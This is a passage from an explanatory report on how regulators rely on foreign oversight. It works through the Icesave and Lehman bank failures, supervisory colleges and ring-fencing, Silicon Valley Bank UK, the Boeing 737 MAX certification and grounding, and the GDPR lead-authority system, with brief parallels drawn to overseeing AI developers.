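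Icelandic officials gave their foreign counterparts a more favourable picture of the banks than the one they had themselves. On 3 March Davíð Oddsson, chair of the central bank's governors, told the Bank of England that the banks' situation was pretty good. On 30 March, according to the central bank's draft minutes, Árnason told the governors that the likelihood of the banks getting through was "very, very little". In July a central bank director told the FME that the state could not take on the deposit guarantees without risking bankruptcy. The Commission found no record that the authorities formally asked Landsbanki that spring to move the accounts. In September the FME complained that the FSA was not cooperating, and asked it to consult the FME before making further demands of the bank.

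The Dutch central bank, the host supervisor in the Netherlands, did even less than its British counterpart. Landsbanki opened Icesave in Amsterdam on 29 May 2008, after the run in Britain, and again used a branch. The Commission found the choice of a branch "nearly incomprehensible", since Dutch law did not restrict a subsidiary's transfers to its parent as British law did. The central bank had just let the branch join its deposit insurance scheme to top up the Icelandic cover. On 14 August it told Landsbanki that it would tolerate no further growth. Landsbanki disputed its power to set such a limit, and the FME wrote that Landsbanki's business was healthy and did well in stress tests. Deposits rose from €1.4 billion on 1 September to €1.7 billion on 29 September. The Dutch and British supervisors worked under the same European directive, but the Dutch read their powers more narrowly and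 turned down an offer to monitor the whole bank's liquidity.

On Friday 3 October the FSA ordered Landsbanki's London branch to put a fifth of its instant-access balances in the Bank of England by Monday. Savers withdrew £318 million over the weekend. On Sunday evening Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, told Landsbanki to send £200 million by the morning or he would have to close the branch to savers. On Monday 6 October Landsbanki asked the Central Bank of Iceland for foreign currency. The governors refused, because they had already lent what they could spare to Kaupthing and expected the withdrawals to continue. The branch closed that evening.

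At 10.10 a.m. on 8 October, the British Treasury froze Landsbanki's assets in the United Kingdom, along with certain assets of the Icelandic government, under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. *Ring-fencing* means making a firm keep assets or controls inside the host country so that they are available there in a crisis. Britain ring-fenced Icesave only through this freeze, two days after the money ran out.

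### Who paid

Iceland's guarantee fund covered each saver up to €20,887, and Britain's deposit insurance scheme, which Landsbanki had joined as a top-up member, covered the rest up to £50,000. Iceland said it could not pay immediately. The British authorities therefore paid everyone, at a total cost of £4.5 billion. This included £800 million above the limit, according to *The Turner Review* (2009), published by the FSA, the British supervisor. The Dutch authorities paid savers in the Netherlands. Iceland's government moved domestic deposits into a new state-owned Landsbanki and left foreign deposits with the old bank.

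Britain and the Netherlands sought repayment from Iceland, and Icelandic voters rejected the terms in two referendums, as Business Recorder's *Iceland fully reimburses Britain for Icesave collapse* recounts. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces EEA rules in Iceland, then took the country to court for not making sure that savers abroad received the minimum €20,000. The Authority lost on all three claims in January 2013. According to the EFTA Court's *Application of the EFTA Surveillance Authority in the Case of Icesave Dismissed* (2013), the directive on deposit insurance let savers sue a scheme that did not pay, but did not oblige the state to pay in its place during a crisis of that size. The court rejected the discrimination claim because Iceland had moved its domestic deposits before the directive's payment rules came into play, and the Authority had confined its case to the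 minimum payment.

The judgment applied only to the law as it stood in 2008, which the EU has since tightened. But it exposed a weakness in the passport. British and Dutch officials had let in a foreign bank on the understanding that its home country insured the customers, and that country turned out to have no legal duty to ensure they were paid.

The old Landsbanki's assets eventually covered the debt. The Dutch central bank had recovered its outlay in full by August 2014, according to the Central Bank of Iceland's *Exemptions and foreign exchange transactions related to Icesave* (2015). HM Treasury's *UK authorities receive final payment from Icesave* (2016) reports that the British government received the last instalment in January 2016, bringing its total recovery from the estate and related lawsuits to £4.6 billion. Both were repaid partly because Iceland's emergency law of October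 2008 had put depositors ahead of the banks' other creditors.

The subsidiaries also failed. On 7 and 8 October the Treasury moved the accounts at Heritable and KSF to ING Direct, a Dutch-owned bank, under the Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008, so their savers did not have to wait for compensation. Landsbanki's lawyers had suggested using the same act for Icesave, but the FSA later told the Special Investigation Commission that this was impossible. The act covered only British companies, and Icesave belonged to an Icelandic one.

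| | Icesave | Kaupthing Edge | Heritable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Landsbanki | Kaupthing | Landsbanki |
| Form in Britain | Branch | Subsidiary | Subsidiary |
| Solvency supervisor | Iceland's FME | Britain's FSA | Britain's FSA |
| In October 2008 | Savers lost access and waited for compensation | Treasury moved the accounts to another bank | Treasury moved the accounts to another bank |
| Creditors' recovery | Full, for depositors | Under 90 per cent | Nearly full |

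A local company thus gave Britain something it could act on within a day, but it did not keep the banks alive or guarantee depositors a better recovery. Savers in the Isle of Man waited years for their money because their local Kaupthing company had placed much of its own with KSF in London. Several British councils, charities and other large depositors also had money in the Icelandic banks or their subsidiaries. UK Parliament's *Report on Icelandic banks* (2009) records that the House of Commons Treasury Committee rejected help for the councils but recommended compensating charities, on that occasion only. In a statement on Parallel Parliament (2012), the Treasury maintained that the freezing order had no direct impact on the failure of KSF or its parent.

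### Lehman's London company

Three weeks before Icesave closed, the failure of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers showed that a local subsidiary may give its host country little protection if the parent holds the cash. The FSA supervised Lehman Brothers International (Europe), a British company with its own directors, but relied heavily on the American authorities to judge whether the whole group was sound.

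PwC's *Joint Administrators' Proposals for Achieving the Purpose of Administration* (2008) describes how Lehman's London company failed. The American parent managed almost all of the group's cash centrally and made payments for its subsidiaries. On Sunday 14 September the London directors asked New York to confirm that it would make Monday's payments. At about 12.30 a.m. New York told them it could not. At 7.56 a.m. a British court put the company into administration, a form of insolvency, and PwC's accountants took over.

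The company had no ready cash, so the administrators borrowed $100 million to pay salaries and other urgent costs. They also sued to recover $8 billion that Lehman had moved to its New York treasury, according to *PWC sues Lehman Bros over European funds removal*.

Running the company was as hard as funding it. It shared computer systems with the rest of the group, many of them hosted and controlled in New York, so the administrators sometimes could not isolate the London company's own data. Even the entry system for its 31-floor London headquarters ran from the United States. For a country that hosts an AI developer, this dependence is a closer parallel than the missing cash, because the developer's local subsidiary may also rely on its parent for records.

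Other host countries acted quickly to keep Lehman assets within their borders. Japan's supervisor stopped Lehman from taking assets out of its Japanese unit on the day of the bankruptcy. The next day Korea suspended the London company's Seoul branch, which held about $400 million. Switzerland's regulator froze $45 million. The administrators recovered money from France only after they agreed to honour redundancy terms for the staff there. Britain was a host country to the American parent but the home country of these branches, so the same kind of ring-fencing now worked against it.

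The London company turned out to have enough assets to pay its debts. Its unsecured creditors received a first payment in November 2012 and had recovered 100p in the pound by 2014, according to PwC's *Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (in administration)*. They were later due about 140p with interest, on debt that had traded as low as 20p, according to City AM's *Lehman lives*. As with Icesave, most of the harm came from the delay in getting the money.

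### Supervisory colleges

Supervisors responded to these failures by cooperating more. The Financial Stability Forum, a club of finance ministries, central banks and supervisors that became the Financial Stability Board in 2009, listed 30 banks and insurers that should each have a supervisory college. By March 2009, 25 had one. The home supervisor chairs the college, and its members are supervisors from countries that matter to the group's stability. They meet in person at least once a year, hold conference calls in between, exchange analysis of the firm's risks, and sometimes agree on a common message to its managers. The FSA acknowledged that colleges created no legal rights or duties and took no formal decisions.

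The Basel Committee published good-practice principles for supervisory colleges in October 2010 and revised them in June 2014. Under the principles, the home supervisor should design the college, often with a small core for the most important hosts and a larger group for the others. It should give hosts the information they need, and hosts should report local problems to it. The 2014 version puts more emphasis on working together between meetings and covers how colleges should fit with *crisis management groups*, which plan for the failure of the largest banks. Neither version changes who is legally responsible for what. Under the Committee's current general standard, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Principle 13* (2024), home and host supervisors should share information and cooperate, and every host should hold the local operations of foreign banks to domestic standards.

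EU law gives supervisory colleges more power. Since the end of 2010, the supervisors of a banking group and its EU subsidiaries have had four months to reach a joint decision on how much capital it needs, and the European Banking Authority can settle disputes. If they cannot agree and nobody refers the dispute to the Authority, the home supervisor decides for the group and each host decides for its own subsidiary. The host of a branch cannot make such a decision. The euro countries went further in November 2014, when the European Central Bank began to supervise their largest banks directly. For those banks, national supervisors in the euro area no longer depend on each other's goodwill, because they work within one system.

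Experience suggests that supervisors cooperate well until governments have to decide who bears a loss. Fortis was a large bank in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and the three countries' authorities had worked together for years. On Sunday 28 September 2008 the three governments agreed to put €11.2 billion into it. By Friday the Dutch state had bought the Dutch parts for €16.8 billion, and the group broke up along national lines.

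The authorities were better prepared when Credit Suisse got into trouble in March 2023. The bank's crisis management group, which included American and British authorities, had spent years on a plan for its failure. Switzerland instead arranged Credit Suisse's sale to UBS, a rival bank, over a weekend. In its review of that year's bank failures, the Financial Stability Board called for better communication with authorities outside the core of such groups. Those can easily include the authorities of a country that depends on a bank but accounts for little of its business.

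The FSA's review had predicted the difficulty in 2009. When a group is short of cash, the home supervisor wants money to move freely to where it is needed. Host supervisors, who can also see that the group is in trouble, want to keep the money where it is. Sharing better information in a college may only make a host act sooner. Colleges are still useful, because a host that acts early can prevent a larger loss. But the home supervisor then has a reason to hold back bad news, as the Bank of England did with BCCI, so a country that relies on a college should also have some power of its own.

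### Local holding companies and limits on branches

From 2001 the Federal Reserve let the American holding companies of well-run foreign banks operate without meeting American capital requirements, because it considered the parents strong enough to support them. It reversed this policy in February 2014. A foreign bank with at least $50 billion of assets in American subsidiaries had to put those subsidiaries under a single American *intermediate holding company* by July 2016. This company must meet American capital and liquidity standards and pass American stress tests. The bank's American branches can stay outside it, but they must keep enough liquid assets in the country to last through the first 14 days of a crisis.

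Michel Barnier, the EU commissioner for financial services, had warned in 2013 that the plan could provoke a protectionist reaction. The EU then adopted its own version in 2019. A foreign group with two or more banks or investment firms in the EU and at least €40 billion of assets there had to bring those institutions under an EU parent company by the end of 2023. The assets of its EU branches count towards the threshold, but the parent company does not have to own the branches.

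Britain based its policy on foreign banks' branches on the type of customer they served. In 2009 the FSA had proposed that host countries be able to insist on a local subsidiary when they doubted either a bank's soundness or its home country's ability to pay. While Britain was in the single market, it could not require this of EEA banks. For banks from elsewhere, its new supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, announced in 2014 that it would accept branches that mainly served companies and financial institutions, if the home supervisor was good enough and shared information. It expected banks that took significant retail deposits to set up a subsidiary. In 2018 it set thresholds, including £100 million of everyday deposits from households and small companies, and a potential cost of £500 million to the deposit insurance scheme. After the passport ended for Britain on 31 December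 2020, the same policy applied to banks from the EEA.

This seems a sensible way to use limited staff. Large companies can look after themselves better than savers can, and few voters lose their savings if a wholesale branch closes. Under the British approach, regulators also don't have to decide whether a foreign supervisor is good in general. It is more useful for a host to ask what its own people would lose if that supervisor failed.

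### Silicon Valley Bank UK

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender that served technology companies, had run a British branch since 2012. As its deposits grew, the branch reached the British limits for branches, and in August 2022 the bank moved the business into a subsidiary, Silicon Valley Bank UK. The subsidiary had its own capital and board, and the Prudential Regulation Authority supervised it.

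On Friday 10 March 2023, American authorities closed Silicon Valley Bank after a run. Its British subsidiary had not made the parent's losses, but customers withdrew around £3 billion from it that day, and in the evening the Bank of England said it intended to put the subsidiary into insolvency. Insured customers would have got up to £85,000 each quickly, but many start-ups had far more than that in their accounts and had salaries to pay. Over the weekend the Bank of England and the Treasury looked for a buyer, and on Monday morning the Bank of England used its legal powers to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. The subsidiary had about £6.7 billion of deposits and £5.5 billion of loans, and HSBC expected its tangible equity (assets minus liabilities, excluding intangibles such as goodwill) to be around £1.4 billion. Depositors lost nothing and taxpayers did not contribute.

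The American government protected every depositor at the bank's American offices but not those at its Cayman Islands branch, whom the receiver treated as ordinary unsecured creditors. Canada's supervisor took control of the Canadian branch, and Germany's froze the German one. Both branches had lent money but taken no deposits. If the British business had still been a branch, its larger depositors would probably have been treated like those in the Caymans, unless British or American officials had made an exception.

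The case only partly supports the British policy. The ring-fence did not stop the run. The FSA had warned that a well-capitalised subsidiary would probably face a liquidity crisis if its group was in trouble, and that its main benefit would be an easier wind-down. A solvent local company gave the Bank of England something to sell, as Heritable and KSF had in 2008, but the sale also needed a buyer with plenty of cash at short notice. For its retail bank to fund the new purchase, HSBC had to get an exemption from a different British rule, also known as ring-fencing, which separates large banks' retail business from their investment banking. It is unclear whether the authorities could have done the same for a bigger subsidiary, or in a week when several banks were failing.

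### Trapped capital

Banks and some home supervisors object that ring-fencing makes a group more likely to fail. Suppose a group has £10 billion of capital and two subsidiaries of equal size in different countries. If it can move money freely, it can absorb a £6 billion loss in either country and have £4 billion left. If each host insists that its subsidiary keep £5 billion, the same loss bankrupts one subsidiary while £5 billion sits unused in the other, and the failure may start a run on both. The group could hold £6 billion in each subsidiary instead, but the extra capital costs money, and customers pay some of that through more expensive loans. In 2010, economists at the International Monetary Fund simulated the effect on 25 European banking groups and found that strict ring-fencing would require them to hold substantially larger capital buffers.

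A host can also do harm by ring-fencing late. Landsbanki's chief executives believed that moving a fifth of the bank's assets to Britain would breach the terms of its loans, which could have brought down the whole bank. They wrote in September 2008 that the FSA's demands might put the bank in great jeopardy. The FSA's call for £200 million on 5 October determined the day the branch closed, but probably not whether the bank survived, since both chief executives later agreed that £200 million would not have been enough.

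Hosts can reply that the argument against local requirements depends on money moving to wherever the losses are. In Lehman's case it went to New York and stayed there, and Japan, Korea and Switzerland then froze the assets they could find. If hosts are going to freeze assets in a crisis anyway, a group is better off knowing in advance how much it must keep in each country. The objection is strongest for a group whose home authority would support its foreign subsidiaries, but a host usually cannot know this beforehand. The FSA noted that governments had organised rescues on an entirely national basis throughout the 2008 crisis. It accepted that local requirements would raise a group's costs, though it could not say precisely by how much, and thought the losses of 2008 justified the extra expense.

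In 2015 the Financial Stability Board settled on a compromise for the world's largest banks. They must have a minimum amount of capital and long-term debt that can absorb losses if they fail. An important foreign subsidiary must have between 75 and 90 per cent of what it would need if it were a separate bank, and the host sets the exact figure after consulting the home authority. The parent can keep the remaining 10 to 25 per cent and send it where it is needed, so the host still has to trust the home country for that part.

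## 2017 to 2021: Foreign regulators rely on US approval of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities rely on one another even more than bank supervisors do. The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft examines the design and issues a *type certificate*, which confirms that the model meets that country's safety rules. Other countries must also approve the model before their airlines can fly it, but they usually *validate* the certificate, accepting most of the home authority's findings and checking only selected points themselves. Validation is a form of *recognition*, which means accepting another country's tests or approval in place of one's own. Proposals for AI safety tests also include recognition.

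Bilateral agreements determine how much the second authority checks. In June 2012 Boeing applied to certify the first 737 MAX with both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), its team concentrated on the main technical novelties it knew about, new compliance problems, and differences between European and American rules. EASA relied on the FAA for the rest.

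The MAX was the fourth generation of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the rule for changed products, Boeing could certify many unchanged parts to older standards, so the MAX kept a cockpit alerting system from early in the 737's history. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017 and EASA validated it the same month. Malindo Air of Malaysia carried the first passengers in May.

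### Boeing's software and the FAA's review

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some manoeuvres its nose tended to rise too easily. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Two sensors on the fuselage measured the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in ordinary flight, and would do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

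Much of the public information about the FAA's review of MCAS comes from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign regulators that the FAA set up after the crashes. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing. It did not update its safety assessment, because it considered the high-speed case the critical one. It also assumed that pilots would rebalance the aircraft after each false activation, so that repeated activations would be no worse than a single one.

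American law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. For the MAX, the FAA initially let a unit of these employees at Boeing accept about 40 per cent of the certification plans, and it delegated more as the project went on. It first kept the safety documents for MCAS, then delegated those too. The Boeing unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each Boeing airliner programme.

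The panel objected that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it. It did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. Boeing had scattered the description of MCAS across several documents. In early 2016 a reference to MCAS disappeared from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully understand the system either. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

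European regulators knew even less. EASA later wrote that MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to it as either a novel or a critical function. Its team had closely examined the new engines, the cockpit displays and the electronic controls for the wing spoilers. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already used an earlier version, but the panel thought the differences were large enough for it to count as a novelty. Because EASA's review started with what was new, Boeing's view probably helped keep MCAS from regulators' attention in Europe as well as in the United States.

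However, a longer list might not have been enough. EASA's original review covered how crews would handle false airspeed readings, but its simulator tests after the crashes showed that the procedure for doing so gave pilots an excessive workload. A faulty angle sensor eventually leads the crew to the same procedure.

### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A mechanic had replaced one of the aircraft's angle sensors the day before, and false readings from the replacement caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. MCAS had also pushed the nose down on the aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. That crew landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had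 cut the power. This account comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure for runaway stabilisers to the flight manual, and EASA published the same order that day. The panel later warned that such changes can fail. After a 2005 crash, the FAA had told 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the cabin altitude horn sounded. An FAA inspector was later on a flight when the horn sounded, and saw that the crew did not put on their masks.

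Boeing was meanwhile redesigning MCAS, but the aircraft kept flying with the original version. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, again after a false sensor reading had triggered MCAS. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

### March 2019

Ethiopian Airlines grounded its remaining MAX aircraft on Sunday 10 March, the day of the crash. The next day China ordered its airlines to stop flying their 96 MAX aircraft, about a quarter of the world's total, by six in the evening. Indonesia followed nine hours later.

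The FAA sent foreign authorities a *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) the same day, stating that it had no data on which "to draw any conclusions or take any actions." It also said it expected to make changes to MCAS compulsory by April. Foreign officials could see from the notice that the FAA already thought the software needed fixing but would let the aircraft fly in the meantime. Only 74 of the 387 MAX aircraft in service were registered in the United States.

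On 12 March, Singapore, Australia, Britain, India and other countries stopped MAX flights. EASA suspended them throughout the European Union, including flights by foreign airlines into or out of the EU. It cited similarities with the Lion Air data and the rarity of two fatal accidents in under six months on such a new model, and noted that it had no direct access to the investigation. Canada still thought a ban was premature.

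Canada reversed its position on Wednesday 13 March, after satellite tracking data suggested that the two flights had moved in similar ways. Its transport minister, Marc Garneau, said the data were not conclusive but "that threshold has been crossed", GeekWire reported. The United States grounded the aircraft hours later, citing refined satellite data and new evidence from the wreckage. By then some 40 countries had acted, according to The Sentinel-Record's *US, Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* (2019). Japan, Russia and South Korea closed their airspace to the MAX on Thursday, and the whole fleet was grounded by 18 March.

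The first countries to ground the MAX had little evidence about the cause, but the crash rate alone was reason to worry. Airliners worldwide were having about one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The MAX fleet was making 8,600 flights a week by March, so it made at most about 160,000 in the 19 weeks between the crashes. At the ordinary rate, the chance of a second fatal crash in that time was about one in fifteen. That estimate doesn't take into account that both aircraft crashed minutes after take-off with control problems. The FAA wanted data on the cause before grounding the aircraft, whereas most other regulators wanted reassurance before letting it fly.

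### The Joint Authorities Technical Review

Christopher Hart, a former head of the American accident investigation board, chaired the panel, which had 28 other members. They came from the FAA, NASA and nine other authorities, including those of China, the EU and Indonesia. They met for a total of four weeks, spent two weeks on Boeing's documents, and sent the FAA 12 main recommendations on 11 October 2019. The recommendations did not have to be unanimous, and the FAA did not ask the panel whether the MAX was ready to fly again.

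The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for changed products, but that the rule was inadequate. It treated each change separately and did not require anyone to assess how the changes worked together, or what the pilots would face when several alarms went off at once. An aircraft could therefore comply with every regulation and still be unsafe. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who approved its work for the FAA. Company procedures made it hard for these employees to take concerns straight to the FAA's engineers.

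Under international rules, a country that takes part in another's accident investigation may not reveal the findings without permission. The country where the aircraft was designed usually takes part and can act on what it learns, but most other countries must rely on it to act in their interest. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, that country will judge the risk using methods shaped by its own regulatory culture. The panel asked the FAA to share as much safety information as it could, and complained that the same restrictions had hampered its own work.

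### Three returns to service

On 1 April 2019 EASA told the FAA that it would carry out its own review. That September EASA's head, Patrick Ky, explained the conditions to the European Parliament. EASA would approve every design change without delegating to the FAA, and would examine other safety-critical systems that the agreement had left to the Americans. It also wanted both crashes fully understood and pilots adequately trained. Ky admitted that the wider review was "not very popular with our American colleagues", according to AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019).

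The second review found problems that the first approval had missed. A fault in one bundle of wires could also have driven the stabiliser out of control, although existing wiring rules should have prevented this. When EASA's pilots simulated a series of failures, some results differed from Boeing's records. EASA concluded that the weaknesses in how Boeing had developed MCAS were not an isolated case.

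| | Grounded | Cleared to fly | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | New software, rewiring, revised manuals, pilot training, a test flight for each aircraft |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | The same changes to the aircraft, plus limits on some precision approaches and a way to silence a false stall warning |
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | Its own approval of the design changes, retrained pilots, clear findings on the crashes |

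The three authorities cleared the MAX to fly again in the reverse of the order in which they had grounded it. EASA also secured a promise from Boeing to make the angle-of-attack data more reliable, first on a later model and then on aircraft already in service. It proposed that foreign airlines flying the MAX into Europe meet requirements equivalent to those for EU airlines.

EASA's independence had limits. For one failure case, it relied partly on tests by other authorities because the pandemic had restricted its access to Boeing's simulator, and it planned to finish the work later. Two days before EASA cleared the aircraft, members of the European Parliament were still questioning the agency's independence from the FAA at a hearing, according to Aviation Today (2021).

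Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. China was then in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a rival airliner, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to safety concerns.

### The price of a second opinion

Ky said in 2021 that EASA would make its own assessment of American aircraft and become more involved in safety-critical systems. He warned that this would delay certification and said questions had already come up over Boeing's new 777X, according to Travel Weekly. A December 2020 US law required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and required the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf.

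Checking everything twice would take a great deal of expert time. EASA put about 20 experts on the MAX for some 20 months, mostly to review the flight controls of that single model. That would be 33 person-years if they worked on nothing else. Mongolia's airline had one MAX. Even EASA, with a staff of 800, cannot review every software analysis from European manufacturers, which Ky called "simply impossible". Repeating the FAA's whole review would also take experts away from the aircraft for which EASA is the home authority. Most countries have to use recognition in some form, and for decades it coincided with a very good safety record.

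A home regulator may be too close to a company that matters to its country's economy. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it regulated. The panel's findings point more to a shortage of staff and information. The FAA can fix a shortage by hiring, but a captured regulator might not use the extra people well. The evidence fits both explanations. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's unit found undue pressure on the unit's employees and had the company take corrective action, but the agency also delegated the MCAS documents to that unit. A foreign authority in 2017 could hardly have known that either problem existed. EASA, the European regulator, is in the same position towards Airbus.

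Selective checking is the obvious compromise for foreign regulators, and Ky insisted that EASA must see everything safety-critical. But someone has to decide what counts as safety-critical. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, which let it do a less rigorous analysis. The panel recommended that manufacturers be made to point out every change in function as early as possible, whatever danger rating they first give it. A foreign authority with few engineers could then choose for itself what to examine, which seems a better use of scarce expertise than repeating the tests that the manufacturer considers important.

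The American and European authorities have since returned to trying to speed up approvals. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reported in June that they would simplify approvals for new kinds of aircraft, and that their leaders would regularly review progress on flight deck automation and data sharing. In November EASA was seeking closer harmonisation with the FAA on helicopters, according to AIN's *EASA Strives to Simplify Rotary-wing Rule-making* (2026).

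Foreign authorities kept the power to close their airspace to the MAX throughout, and they could use it within a day and without understanding MCAS. Most airlines could bear this because they had other aircraft to fly, including thousands of older 737s, but Boeing lost about $20 billion directly. Boeing could still take European orders for the MAX, but no airline could carry passengers on it in Europe until EASA was satisfied.

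## 2018 to 2026: Europe gives each technology company one lead data-protection authority

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, created a stronger system for overseeing technology companies than a supervisory college. One national authority takes charge of a company on behalf of every EU country it serves, and the other authorities can overrule it by a vote. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein also take part, for a total of 30 countries. Lawyers call the system the *one-stop-shop*, and the authority in charge is the *lead supervisory authority*.

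Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for each of them. It has also been the lead authority for OpenAI since February 2024. Ireland, which has 5.4 million people, thus became the main privacy regulator of American technology companies for the EU's population of about 450 million.

### How the one-stop-shop works

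*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, covers any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU, wherever the company is. It lets each national authority demand information, inspect premises and equipment, fine a company, and ban it from using personal data. If the company has an office in the EU and its use of data affects people in several countries, one authority takes the lead.

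Which authority leads depends on where the company makes its decisions about data. A *controller* is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Its *main establishment* is normally its central administration in the EU, but if another of its EU offices makes those decisions and has the power to carry them out, that office counts instead. The authority in the country of the main establishment leads, and the company deals only with that authority on cross-border matters. If the company has only one EU office, the authority in that office's country leads.

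The lead authority investigates but cannot decide alone. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII* reproduces the cooperation rules, which require it to send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, such as those whose residents the case substantially affects. They have four weeks to raise reasoned objections. If nobody objects, the draft binds them all. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the heads of the national authorities sit. The Board has up to two months to decide by a two-thirds majority. After that a simple majority is enough, and the chair breaks a tie. The lead authority must then issue a final decision based on the Board's decision within a month.

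These time limits start only when the lead authority has produced a draft. The GDPR requires only that the lead authority act "without delay" during the investigation that precedes the draft.

An authority that does not want to wait for the lead can act by itself in a few ways. It can handle a purely local case if the lead declines it. If another authority does not respond to its request for help within a month, it can take a provisional measure at home. In exceptional circumstances it can use the *urgency procedure* to impose immediate measures on its own territory for up to three months. It can then ask the Board for a binding decision, due within two weeks. Norway used this procedure in July 2023 to temporarily ban Meta from using Norwegians' behaviour to target advertising. That October the Board extended the ban to all 30 countries and instructed Ireland to impose it.

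### Companies that decide outside the EU

The law does not say outright what happens if a company has several European offices but makes its decisions about data in California. France's authority asked the Board about this in October 2023. The Board answered in *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024) that such a company has no main establishment, so the one-stop-shop does not apply and every national authority can act against it.

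The Board relied partly on the law's history. The European Commission's first draft had allowed a company to have a main establishment even if it made no decisions about data in the EU, and legislators removed that passage. The Board also reasoned that a lead authority is useful because it is close to the people who can answer its questions and change what the company does with data, and that it has no such advantage over other authorities if those people are on another continent.

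A company has to do more than name its preferred regulator. It must prove where it makes the relevant decisions, with evidence such as its records of how it uses data, and any authority concerned may dispute the claim. Under a test like this, the Bank of England would have been BCCI's lead supervisor from the start, regardless of where the bank was registered.

However, the opinion dealt with companies that have offices in several EU countries and expressly set aside those with only one. The definition of a main establishment, which includes the test about decisions, applies only to companies with several offices. Read literally, the law gives a company with a single EU office a lead authority even if it makes no decisions there, and the company could lose that authority by opening a second office.

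### Ireland's draft fines and final fines

The Board has overruled the Irish authority in several of its largest cases. In each of the four below, it told Ireland to increase its proposed fine, or to impose one where Ireland had proposed none. Times are measured to the announcement of the final decision.

| Case | Started | Fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
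| Twitter: late report of a data breach | January 2019 | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 | 1 year 11 months |
| WhatsApp: poor information for users | December 2018 | €30–50 million | €225 million | 2 years 9 months |
| Facebook: legal basis for targeted advertising | May 2018 | €28–36 million | €210 million | 4 years 7 months |
| Facebook: sending data to the United States | August 2020 | None | €1.2 billion | 2 years 9 months |

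WhatsApp is the clearest example of where the time went. Ireland opened its inquiry in December 2018, according to Law Society of Ireland's *DPC hits WhatsApp with record GDPR fine* (2021), and sent its draft to the other authorities 24 months later. Eight of them objected. Ireland tried for months to reach agreement, then referred the dispute to the Board on 3 June 2021, according to Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*. The Board decided eight weeks later, on 28 July. The final fine was at least four and a half times the fine in the draft, and Pinsent Masons attribute €90 million of it to a breach of the transparency principle that the Board had added.

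The Facebook advertising case began with a complaint from the Austrian campaign group noyb on the day the GDPR came into force. Ireland's regulator accepted Facebook's argument that its contract with users allowed it to use their data for advertising, but the Board rejected it. The Board also told the regulator to investigate how Meta, Facebook's parent company, used sensitive data. The regulator challenged that instruction in court and lost in January 2025, more than six and a half years after the complaint.

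*Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, describes an incentive for companies to base themselves wherever the regulator is busiest or slowest. It also quotes noyb's claim that Ireland had collected only 0.6 per cent of the fines it had announced against large companies. Noyb made this claim in September 2025, when Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, as one of its three data-protection commissioners.

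Ireland has a reasonable defence on several of these points. By July 2024 it had imposed about €2.8 billion in fines, more than any other country in the system. In 2025 it imposed €531 million of the €1.15 billion total, and nearly all of Ireland's share came from one decision on TikTok's transfers of data to China. Under Irish law the authority cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and companies appeal the big ones, so the low collection rate is mostly due to the time court proceedings take. Few authorities impose fines often. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000.

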